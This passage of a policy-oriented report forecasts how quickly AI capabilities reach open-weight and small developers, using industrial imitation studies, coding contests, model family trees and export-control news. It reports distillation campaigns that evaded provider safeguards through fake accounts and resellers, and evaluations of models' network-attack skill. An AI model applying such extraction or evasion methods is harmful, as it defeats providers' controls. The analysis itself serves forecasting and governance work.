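Researchers have measured the AI lag too few times to show whether more developers or freer sharing would shorten it, but other fields have better data. Economists have timed imitation in industries from chemicals to electronics, and other researchers have studied programming contests in which they could trace every copied line of code. Firms often needed years to bring out a rival product, so AI models spread unusually fast by comparison. In the contests, sharing mostly helped people improve a method they already had. Extra rivals made only a small difference, and constant sharing could stop a group from finding a better method.

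### How long imitation took in industry

In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published the first measurements of what it costs to imitate a new product. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. The study measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's research until its product went on sale, and its cost figures included any factory the imitator had to build.

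On average, imitating a product took about 70% of the time and 65% of the money spent on the original, but for about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator had. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to develop, often because the innovator had practical know-how that its patents did not reveal.

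Patents delayed imitators less than people commonly believed. In *R&D and Innovation* (1984), Mansfield reports that rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years. The firms thought patents had delayed rivals by less than a few months in about half the cases, and by four years or more in about 15%.

Those figures concern the first firm to imitate a product, but the last firms to adopt an important new technique were much slower. In American coal, steel, railways and brewing, it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to start using one. Firms that spent more on research tended to adopt sooner, which suggests that a small developer without a research team may be slow to use even a published method.

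Rivals usually found out about new technology well before they could sell their own version. Mansfield's survey of 100 American firms, published in 1985, found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured the spread of ideas through citations and found longer lags between firms, most commonly 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations take longer to appear because someone has to build on an idea and write about it after hearing of it.

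The delay before competitors enter a new market has also fallen greatly. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time from launch until later competitors began to enter for 46 major product innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. They attribute the change mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and partly to market growth.

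### How far AI departs from the pattern

The best open-weight models have usually matched closed ones after two to ten months, between a twentieth and a quarter of the latest average delay in Agarwal and Gort. But that average is about 50 years old and came at the end of a long decline. The delay fell from 33 years to 3.4 between about 1900 and 1977, halving roughly every 23 or 24 years. At that pace, it would now be nine or ten months. Two points are a poor basis for a trend or a forecast, but the comparison makes the AI lag look like a somewhat faster continuation of an old tendency.

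The comparison also mixes two kinds of event. Agarwal and Gort timed the arrival of competitors in a new product market, while the AI lag is usually the time one language model takes to match a slightly older one. GPT-3 is a closer parallel because it was the first model of its kind. Researchers outside the leading companies waited 23 months for a comparable model they could download, a little over half of the 3.4 years.

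Imitating GPT-3 was also cheap by industrial standards. Cottier estimates that Meta's replica cost about 12% as much in computing as OpenAI's original, compared with Mansfield's average of 65%. Part of the saving came from improvements in chips between the two models. AI developers also don't have to build a new factory for each model, or get a regulator's approval for each product as drug companies do.

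Mansfield's 70% is not itself a lag, because an imitator may start before the original is on sale. Let T be the time the innovator needs, r the fraction of that time the imitator needs, and h how long after the innovator the imitator starts. Then

lag = h + rT − T

Suppose a closed model takes 12 months to develop and r is 0.7. A follower who starts on the day of its release finishes 8.4 months later. To finish four months after the release, the follower must either start more than four months before it or take only a third as long as the leader did. Both are plausible for AI. Followers can start work on a promising idea as soon as they hear of it, and distillation lets them skip some of the work once the leader's model is out. Mansfield's results suggest that r will vary a good deal between capabilities, so the average lag is a poor predictor of the lag for any one of them.

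Industrial history is less helpful on whether having more firms makes copying faster. Mansfield found that industries where imitation was cheap tended to be less dominated by a few large firms, and the relationship was surprisingly close. But cheap imitation also makes it easier for new firms to enter, so having many competitors may be a result of fast copying rather than its cause. Similarly, in AI, hundreds of small developers exist largely because they can download models that somebody else has trained.

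### Adding rivals to a contest

Contests avoid this problem when chance determines how many rivals a person faces. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) used records from TopCoder, which held programming contests roughly every week. Several hundred people typically entered, and each had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20 and ranked the people in each room against one another. Most rooms had between 15 and 20 contestants, partly because some people registered but didn't turn up.

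Every room in a division received the same problems, so Boudreau and colleagues could compare larger and smaller rooms working on the same task, after adjusting for the contestants' skill. Their data cover 645 problems from 2001 to 2007, or 9,661 room-problem pairs. The points available for a problem started to fall as soon as a contestant opened it, so a high score required writing a correct program quickly.

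Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by 4.6 points, from a typical level of 283. Boudreau and colleagues interpret this as people trying less hard when they are less likely to win. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. More contestants meant more chances of an exceptional result, which roughly made up for the lost effort.

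The effect depended on the kind of problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry or sorting, and could be solved by a standard method. In one of these, contestants had to calculate how many playing cards it would take to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the submitted answers were correct. The other problems combined several fields. One required contestants to calculate the chance that a basketball team would score, given its opponents' interference. Of the 338 people who opened that problem, 47 solved it.

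| Effect of one more rival | Average score | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems from one field | −8.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Problems that combine fields | −2.3 points | +2.2 points |

More rivals therefore worsened the best result on routine problems and seem to have improved it on uncertain ones. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant. The improvement of 2.2 points per added contestant is less certain, because the published standard errors imply an error of roughly 1.9 points. Even if the estimate is right, going from 15 contestants to 20 would raise the best score by only 11 points, or about 3.5%. The best-of-N calculation in the section on copying also predicts a small gain for that change, 0.13 standard deviations.

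Reproducing an existing capability is probably more like the routine problems, since everyone knows it can be done and often roughly how. If so, having many rivals might discourage some developers. A small team has less reason to spend months on an open version of a new model if five others are likely to release one first. But AI developers can do well without coming first, and those who fall behind have more than 75 minutes to catch up. The contests are also weak evidence about numbers as large as 300 or 600, and contestants couldn't use one another's code while writing their own.

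### When everyone can copy the leader

Another series of contests was designed around copying. MathWorks, which makes the programming language MATLAB, held 19 of them between 1998 and 2012. Each lasted a week and set a problem that nobody could solve perfectly in that time. As soon as the organisers had scored an entry, anyone could see its score, read its code and submit an improved version. An average of 120 people took part in each contest, mostly for recognition, since the prizes were small items such as T-shirts.

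Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, analysed all 47,967 contest entries. By the end of a contest, the best solution scored on average 40 times better than the first. Nearly everyone copied. At least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries, and half of all entries were almost identical to the leading one, with a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

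Most entries were what Miu and colleagues call tweaks, small changes to the leading solution. Others, called leaps, had little in common with it. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one overall, but by 16 to one among the entries that took the lead, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. The leaps that did so brought gains about 11 times as large on average. Multiplying the number of successes by the average gain gives tweaks roughly 60% of the total improvement and leaps 40%.

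Copying also combined the work of many people who never dealt with each other directly. Nine in ten entries took their code from five or fewer recent entries, but those had borrowed from earlier ones, so the code in a successful entry originally came from 19 contestants on average. Small AI developers do something similar when they fine-tune a model that someone else has already fine-tuned.

The drawback was a loss of variety. As a contest went on, more and more people worked on versions of the same program, and Miu and colleagues warn that this can leave a group stuck with a second-rate approach. A new idea that doesn't take the lead at once tends to attract no followers, even if a few days of polishing would have made it the winner. In a later study of the same contests, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (2020), they found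 that most progress came from people who switched between copying and trying new things.

These contests show how people behave when they can freely copy each other's code, but not how much the copying helped, because the researchers had no matching contests in which entrants had to keep their code private.

### Sharing early or late

Boudreau and Lakhani made that comparison in a field experiment on TopCoder. Their working paper, *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013), says they divided 733 people into matched, independent groups. The task was a computational biology problem from a medical school. According to Joho the Blog's notes on a talk by Lakhani (2014), the contest lasted two weeks, and participants were randomly assigned to one of three sets of sharing rules. The main contrast was between groups that could see others' solutions during the contest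 and groups that could see them only at the end. The journal version is *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015).

When people shared only at the end, more of them took part, and they worked harder and tried a wider range of approaches. But much of that work went into approaches that were not very good, according to Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the experiment. When people shared early, they tried fewer approaches, and their scores rose steadily until they clustered around the best score anyone had reached.

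The experiment supports both sides of the argument about openness. Early sharing reduces the incentive to work on a problem, because others can take the result, but the work people still do is better directed. Innovation Growth Lab suggests that early sharing is probably more useful when an effective solution already exists, and that late sharing is probably more useful when nobody has found one.

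That distinction matters for how AI capabilities spread because followers are trying to do something that somebody else has already done, so they have less need for variety than a laboratory looking for a new capability. If the result carries over to AI, followers should catch up sooner the more openly they share partial results, even if sharing makes them less likely to overtake the leader with a method of their own.

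### Groups that are only partly connected

A 2016 laboratory experiment shows how too much sharing can prevent a discovery. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd asked 144 students in Montpellier to find a cure for an imaginary virus by combining six ingredients. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* explains that the most effective treatments depended on two intermediate discoveries. The students worked in groups of six. In some groups, all six could always see one another's solutions. In the rest, according to *Collective minds*, the students worked in three pairs and exchanged members twice.

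ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that 58% of members of the partly connected groups found the most complex remedies, while nobody in the fully connected groups did. The 58% probably refers to groups, not members. The 144 students made 24 groups, and if half of these were partly connected, seven successes out of 12 would be 58%. In that case the result is unlikely to be luck. If the seven successes had been spread at random among the 24 groups, the chance of all seven being in partly connected groups would be about 1 in 440.

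This probably happened because the fully connected students all copied the first good solution they saw. They could then go further along one path, but nobody was left to make the discovery on the other. The separated pairs sometimes followed different paths, and a student who changed pairs brought what the old pair had learned.

Complete isolation would not have worked either, because somebody has to combine A and B. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) used a computer model to show that knowledge accumulates best when a population has an intermediate level of division. A later review, *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, likewise explains that people's solutions become too similar when there are too many links between them, and that nobody combines the solutions when there are too few.

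Derex and Boyd's experiment is weak evidence that barriers between AI developers speed up progress. They designed the task so that the best solution required two separate lines of discovery, and it's unclear how many AI capabilities are like that. Their students also had no finished cure to study, whereas followers can study a model that a leading laboratory has released. AI developers already work in partly separate groups, because they use different base models and languages and because the leading laboratories keep secrets, and perhaps some of these barriers do preserve useful variety. But for copying a capability that already exists, the field experiment is more relevant, and its results favour sharing.

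### The NanoGPT speedrun

The closest AI equivalent to these contests is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The researcher Keller Jordan started it in 2024, building on code by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Contestants must train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it predicts a standard collection of web text to a fixed level of accuracy. The original model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Anyone can take the code behind the current record, change it and submit a faster version.

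| Date | Record |
| --- | --- |
| May 2024 (starting point) | 45 minutes |
| June 2024 | 31 minutes |
| Early October 2024 | 25 minutes |
| Mid-October 2024 | 12 minutes |
| Late November 2024 | 4.7 minutes |
| Mid-January 2025 | 3.0 minutes |
| Late October 2025 | 2.3 minutes |

Because the chips stay the same, cost is proportional to time. The cost of reaching this fixed level therefore fell 15-fold in less than eight months, then only 1.3-fold in the next nine. Those rates are roughly 70-fold and 1.4-fold a year. Contestants have kept finding improvements, but these have become smaller and taken more code. Progress also slowed in the MathWorks contests, where after the first day or two so many people had worked on the leading entry that it was hard to beat.

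This slowdown matters for the waiting times calculated earlier. Estimates of how fast the cost of a capability falls range from about threefold to 60-fold a year, and the speedrun's rate of improvement has been both above and below that range on a single task. Someone who measured the rate over the first eight months and extended it would have expected a record of around seven seconds by late October 2025. Extending the rate from June to early October 2024, when the record fell by only a fifth, would have led to the opposite mistake, because the record then halved in two weeks.

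The speedrun may exaggerate both the early burst and the slowdown. Karpathy wrote the starting code to be clear and faithful to GPT-2, so contestants could begin by adding improvements that other developers already knew about. Contestants also have to keep the task and hardware fixed, while a developer who wants a cheaper model can use distillation or start from someone else's weights.

At least one method developed in public for the speedrun has carried over to very large models. The October 2024 records used Muon, a new optimiser, the part of the training program that calculates how to adjust the weights after each step. Within a year, Moonshot AI had used a modified version to train Kimi K2, one of the leading open-weight models. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model.

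Other improvements are less likely to carry over. Some came from software that makes better use of the particular chips, and one record fell by about a minute only because contestants installed a newer version of a standard programming library. Others are settings that suit one small model. A method's benefit can also grow or shrink as models get larger, as the experiments on scale described earlier show. The 20-fold fall in training time since 2024 is therefore not an estimate of how much the same changes would save a frontier developer.

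### What an attempt costs

Copying worked so well for contestants in large part because they lost little when an attempt failed. In the MathWorks contests, only about 6% of entries, or one in 17, improved on the leading score. If each attempt costs $600, as fine-tuning Alpaca did, 17 attempts cost about $10,000, which many small developers could pay between them. If each costs $1.7 million, Cottier's estimate for the final training run of Meta's GPT-3 replica, 17 attempts cost nearly $29 million. A crowd of small developers should therefore make fast progress on anything they can test cheaply, such as fine-tuning methods, safeguard removal and tools that run on top of a model. Progress on changes that require a large training run depends more on how many developers can pay for one than on how many developers there are.

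The contests also gave everybody the leader's complete program. A small AI developer is in a similar position after an open-weight release, although the training data and code are often left out. With a closed model, the developer can see only the answers. The contest evidence is therefore most relevant to how quickly people improve and adapt a model once its weights are public. The industrial evidence is closer to the earlier stage, when a well-funded laboratory must reproduce what a rival keeps secret.

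We can't tell from this work what would happen if the number of AI developers doubled. TopCoder's rooms varied in size by only about five people, and the speedrun has no smaller group of contestants to compare it with. Still, the studies give some reason to expect the effect to be small compared with that of sharing. An extra contestant changed the best score by a few points at most, whereas a published solution gave everyone else a new starting point at once. To forecast when small developers will have a capability, it is probably more useful to ask which laboratories are likely to release the weights of a model that has it than to count the developers.

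## Whether small developers lead or depend on a few suppliers

Small developers mostly adapt models that larger laboratories have released, so they get a capability only after one of those laboratories publishes a model good enough to build on. The number of small developers therefore matters less to how fast capabilities spread than it would if they created new capabilities themselves. The laboratories that publish the best weights also depend on suppliers. Some appear to rely on answers from closed American models, and at least one rents its chips abroad.

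### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped how the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face descend from one another. A fine-tuned model's record can include a tag that names its parent, the model it started from, and they joined these links into family trees. Other links lead to quantised copies (compressed versions with less precise weights), adapters (small sets of extra weights) and merges of several models. When they compared relatives, they kept only fine-tunes, because a merged model has more than one parent, and quantised copies and adapters rarely have offspring.

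One of the trees starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. Granite 3.1 has 18 children: 13 quantised copies and five fine-tunes. Only two of them have children of their own, but the tree still reaches a fifth generation.

Fine-tunes in the study are concentrated among popular parent models. The data include 191,072 links from a fine-tune to its parent and 119.8 million pairs of fine-tunes that share a parent, so the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings. Two fine-tunes picked at random have a 1 in 152 chance of sharing a parent, the same as if 152 equally popular models had produced them all. About 79% have no recorded grandparent, so they started directly from a model at the root of a tree. A few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations, but many families consist mostly of direct copies and variants of one popular model.

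The number of suppliers is probably well below 152, because a company usually releases each model in several sizes and the study counts each size as a separate family. But some developers don't record a parent, which makes their models look like roots. The counts also cover every kind of model, and the one with the most children, FLUX.1-dev, generates images.

Variants often differ from their parents in the same ways, and siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Parent and child listed different tasks in 23% of cases. Children usually listed fewer languages, most often English. Their documentation was about half as long, and in about 30% of cases it contained a phrase showing that software had written it. Licences differed in 15% of cases and tended to drift from a company's own restrictive terms towards permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's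 licence. A supplier who attaches conditions to a model therefore can't count on them surviving even one round of fine-tuning.

None of these traits measures ability. A quantised copy can do no more than the original, and a model fine-tuned to write in a certain style may do less. Most variants are not evidence of new capability, so a count of 300,000 Qwen derivatives shows little beyond Qwen's popularity. The ten largest families grew along S-curves, as the Bass model would predict if each variant inspired others. But these curves only show when people uploaded variants. The capability was available from the first day, when anyone could download the base model.

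### Waiting for a base model, then adapting it

A small developer's lag has two parts:

lag = R + A

R is the time from the first model with a capability until someone releases a base model good enough to adapt, and A is the time needed to adapt it. Having more small developers has almost no effect on R, but it can shorten A for the fastest of them, down to the minimum time the work takes.

R depends on how many suppliers there are and how often they release models. Suppose n laboratories each publish a new model every I months, on unrelated schedules, and each new model matches what closed models could do D months earlier. A capability that appears in a closed model today then reaches small developers after an average of

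R = D + I/(n + 1)

If D is two months, about the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release, and I is six months, then R averages five months with one supplier and would average three months with five equally good ones. Real suppliers are not equally good, so having five helps less than this.

In some well-known cases, the second stage took less than a month. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked on 3 March 2023, a week after its announcement, and Stanford's Alpaca followed ten days later. On 30 March a group from Berkeley and other universities introduced Vicuna, fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, together with six smaller models trained on R1's answers. Three weeks later, another Berkeley group released DeepScaleR, a further-trained version of the smallest of the six. It has only 1.5 billion parameters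 but scored 43% on a mathematics contest, compared with 40% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

| Small model | Closed model it followed | Base model available | R | A | Reported cost of adapting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | LLaMA leak, 3 March 2023 | 93 days | 10 days | Under $600 |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | LLaMA leak, 3 March 2023 | 93 days | 27 days | About $300 |
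| DeepScaleR | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1 and its smaller versions, 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 21 days | About $4,500 |

In each case, developers spent more than three quarters of the lag waiting for the base model. The split is approximate because university researchers could request LLaMA from Meta before it leaked. These three projects are also famous successes, and a typical developer would have taken longer. None of the three matched the closed model in general ability. DeepScaleR caught up on competition mathematics, while Alpaca and Vicuna resembled ChatGPT mostly in the style of their answers.

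Sometimes developers already have a suitable base model but lack a teacher model or a training method. In January 2025, a team led from Stanford made a reasoning model called s1 from a Qwen model that Alibaba had published the previous September. Training took only 1,000 worked examples and 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $20 at $3 per chip-hour. The reasoning in those examples came from one of Google's Gemini models, which had been out for about six weeks, so s1 became possible only when a suitable teacher appeared. TinyZero, a Berkeley project from the same month, needed neither a new base model nor a teacher. Within four days of R1's release, the project used R1's published training method to train a small Qwen model to reason through a number game, for less than $30.

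Small developers sometimes lead on methods. Moonshot used Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun, to train one of its largest models. But a large laboratory still had to pay for that training run before anyone could download the model.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains a student model to produce them. If x is a question and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible:

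−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to each next token of the teacher's answer. In the version Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns from all the teacher's probabilities rather than one chosen answer. If the teacher gives one word a 70% chance and another 20%, the student learns both figures. Anyone with the teacher's weights can do this. A customer of a closed service normally sees only the chosen text, and often only a summary of the reasoning behind it, so the student learns less from each answer.

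AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that followed the usual steps. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to train Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction is that a team pays for an expensive query once, then can keep the answer and train on it as often as it likes.

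The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. A teacher model's answers cover only what it could do when it gave them. To learn newer capabilities, a developer needs access to the next model, and the company that runs a closed model can block accounts, hide the model's reasoning or change its answers. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that the leading American companies had had mixed success preventing misuse of their models, because strict controls also make the products harder for ordinary customers to use.

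According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. This argument applies better to a follower's next model than to a finished one, which keeps what it has learned. It does not apply when the teacher is an open-weight model such as R1, because anyone with a copy can query it indefinitely.

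Some American developers also depend on Chinese labs. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models.

### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. All six Chinese companies release open-weight models that small developers build on.

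The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the agencies' claims that DeepSeek has run organised campaigns against four American model families since late 2024, that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT starting in mid-2025, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. According to the agencies, the operators used fake accounts, resellers that hid where requests came from, and prompts to make a model write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. When a company blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of acquiring data this way. If so, that figure understates the cost of building such a model without another model's outputs.

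None of the six companies answered requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and Beijing also rejected them the next day, as the Associated Press (2026) reported. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in Chengdu that July. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes that the American agencies also call the technique legitimate but object to the coordinated extraction and the evasion of controls.

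The most important disagreement for forecasting is over how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The agencies call it "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

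The amount of text a developer takes from another company's model does not show how much it depends on that model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, writes that Anthropic has linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. If each contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 46 billion, or 0.3% of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2. But s1 became much better at reasoning with only 1,000 examples, so a small amount of the right text can greatly improve a model that has already learned a lot from other sources.

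Safeguards that make leading models harder to distill offer a better test of whether smaller developers depend on them. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters in November 2026 that new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed its work, and that it had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person who partly blamed the safeguards. Distillation evidently matters to both companies. Yet Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had one of the shortest lags on record. Both companies may have relied on answers collected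 before the safeguards improved, so models released in the first half of 2027 should be more informative.

### Chips in other countries

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them from getting round the restrictions this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,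 Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented computers abroad. In the worst case, where it loses that access entirely, Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to anonymous sources cited by The Business Times. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, but the rule could still delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

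Under the formula for R, if Moonshot were small developers' only supplier, doubling its interval would raise the average R from five months to eight. If it were one of five equally good suppliers and the others kept to their schedules, R would rise only from 3.0 months to 3.1. If all five slowed down together, R would rise to four months. The new rule and the safeguards against distillation affect many Chinese laboratories at once, so the laboratories' delays will probably be correlated. A laboratory short of chips may also release weaker models, which would increase D as well.

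### Training without a supplier

Small developers could escape their dependence on a few suppliers by pooling their own computers to train large models. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) predicted that five developments would weaken rules aimed at large, visible data centres: decentralised training, small models, hidden models, augmented models and open-weight models. Open-weight models have since become very capable, but decentralised training has so far made much less difference.

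Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways of training a model that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across several of its data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers and no central organisation is in charge. No project had fully achieved this by mid-2025.

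Both use data parallelism. Each site has a copy of the model, trains it on a different part of the data and regularly combines its changes with the other sites' changes. Ordinary training does this after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer algorithms let each site train alone for many steps before combining changes, which can cut communication by a factor of about 500, so a home internet connection may be enough. The start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model on several continents this way, combining changes only once every 38 minutes.

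Even Prime Intellect, one of the best-known companies in decentralised training, found it more practical to depend on a supplier. By mid-2025, it and another start-up, Nous Research, had pre-trained models of about 10 billion parameters over the internet. These did worse on tests than ordinary models of similar size, though the aim was to show that the method worked. Prime Intellect also used volunteers' computers to train an existing model further by reinforcement learning, but the result, INTELLECT-2, seemed to do worse than the original. Start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total, and Prime Intellect hoped to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. INTELLECT-3, which it released that November, started from one of Z.ai's open-weight base models and used 512 chips in a single cluster.

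INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, was trained on about a trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took 6 × 10²² operations. The largest training runs today use around 10²⁶, or about 1,700 times as many. If the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and 16-fold a year, a pool of computers that stayed the size of INTELLECT-1's would take 2.7 to 6.8 years to match one of today's largest models.

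A pool could become much larger. Folding@Home, a project in which volunteers simulated proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and passed 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, it would perform nearly 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about a twelfth of a run of 10²⁶. But Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the figure directly to AI, which involves a very different kind of calculation. Data parallelism still requires each site to hold a copy of the model, and home computers rarely have enough memory for a large one. It is unclear whether methods that split one model across many computers can also work over slow connections.

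Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to keep the lead, because large companies can also adopt any improvement in these methods. They think decentralised training would matter most if the current suppliers stopped publishing weights. They also think it suits post-training better than pre-training. If that is right, pooled computers will shorten A sooner than they replace the suppliers who determine R.

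### If the suppliers stopped

If the large laboratories stopped publishing weights, small developers could still use and improve today's open-weight models. Forecasts would therefore change only for capabilities that no open-weight model has yet.

If some suppliers stopped releasing their weights, the effect on small developers would depend on which suppliers remained. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model on 3 December 2026 had a lag 84 days longer than the best Chinese one, so small developers would have been that much further behind if every Chinese laboratory had kept its weights private. The difference could later grow, because American developers also learn from Chinese models. A supplier might also keep its largest model closed and publish only smaller ones, and small developers would then lose the benefits that come only with scale.

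If all the large suppliers stopped releasing open models, the lag would grow by a month every month until someone else trained and released a better one. For a developer with $1 million trying to match a model that cost $100 million, the central estimate based on falling costs is one and a half to three years. The longer end seems more realistic here because the fastest measured rates of cost decline include models that learned from other finished models. Small developers could still train on the outputs of closed models, but only as long as the owners failed to prevent it.

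A forecast should therefore treat the two cases separately. Suppose there is an 80% chance that suppliers continue and small developers get a certain capability in five months, and a 20% chance that suppliers stop and it takes 30 months. The average is ten months, which matches neither case. A tester who planned for ten months would be five months late in the more likely case. The probability that suppliers will continue deserves more attention than small changes in the measured lag, because a single decision by a company or a government could quickly change that probability and move the expected date by two years.

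## Whether dangerous capabilities spread at the same speed

Most measured lags describe general ability, but testers and regulators worry about particular skills, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Two models with the same general score can differ widely in such a skill, so a forecaster who knows only the general scores can misjudge how useful each model would be to an attacker. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August 2026. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in building a working attack on software, GLM-5.3 scored 54% and Kimi K3 scored 32%. Z.ai ran both tests, and CAISI also measured 32% for Kimi K3.

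### The lag in hacking skills

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. It compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, and eight require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

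AISI also tested whether the models could complete a long attack without help. Its main test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model even when it came out. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 but understates how far behind V4 Pro was on this test.

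AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. When a model stalls, the result doesn't show whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Losing track would fit the earlier finding that open-weight models do less well on other kinds of long tasks.

On shorter tasks, hacking skill may spread faster than general ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber capabilities, it judged GLM-5.2 to be similar to a closed model from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

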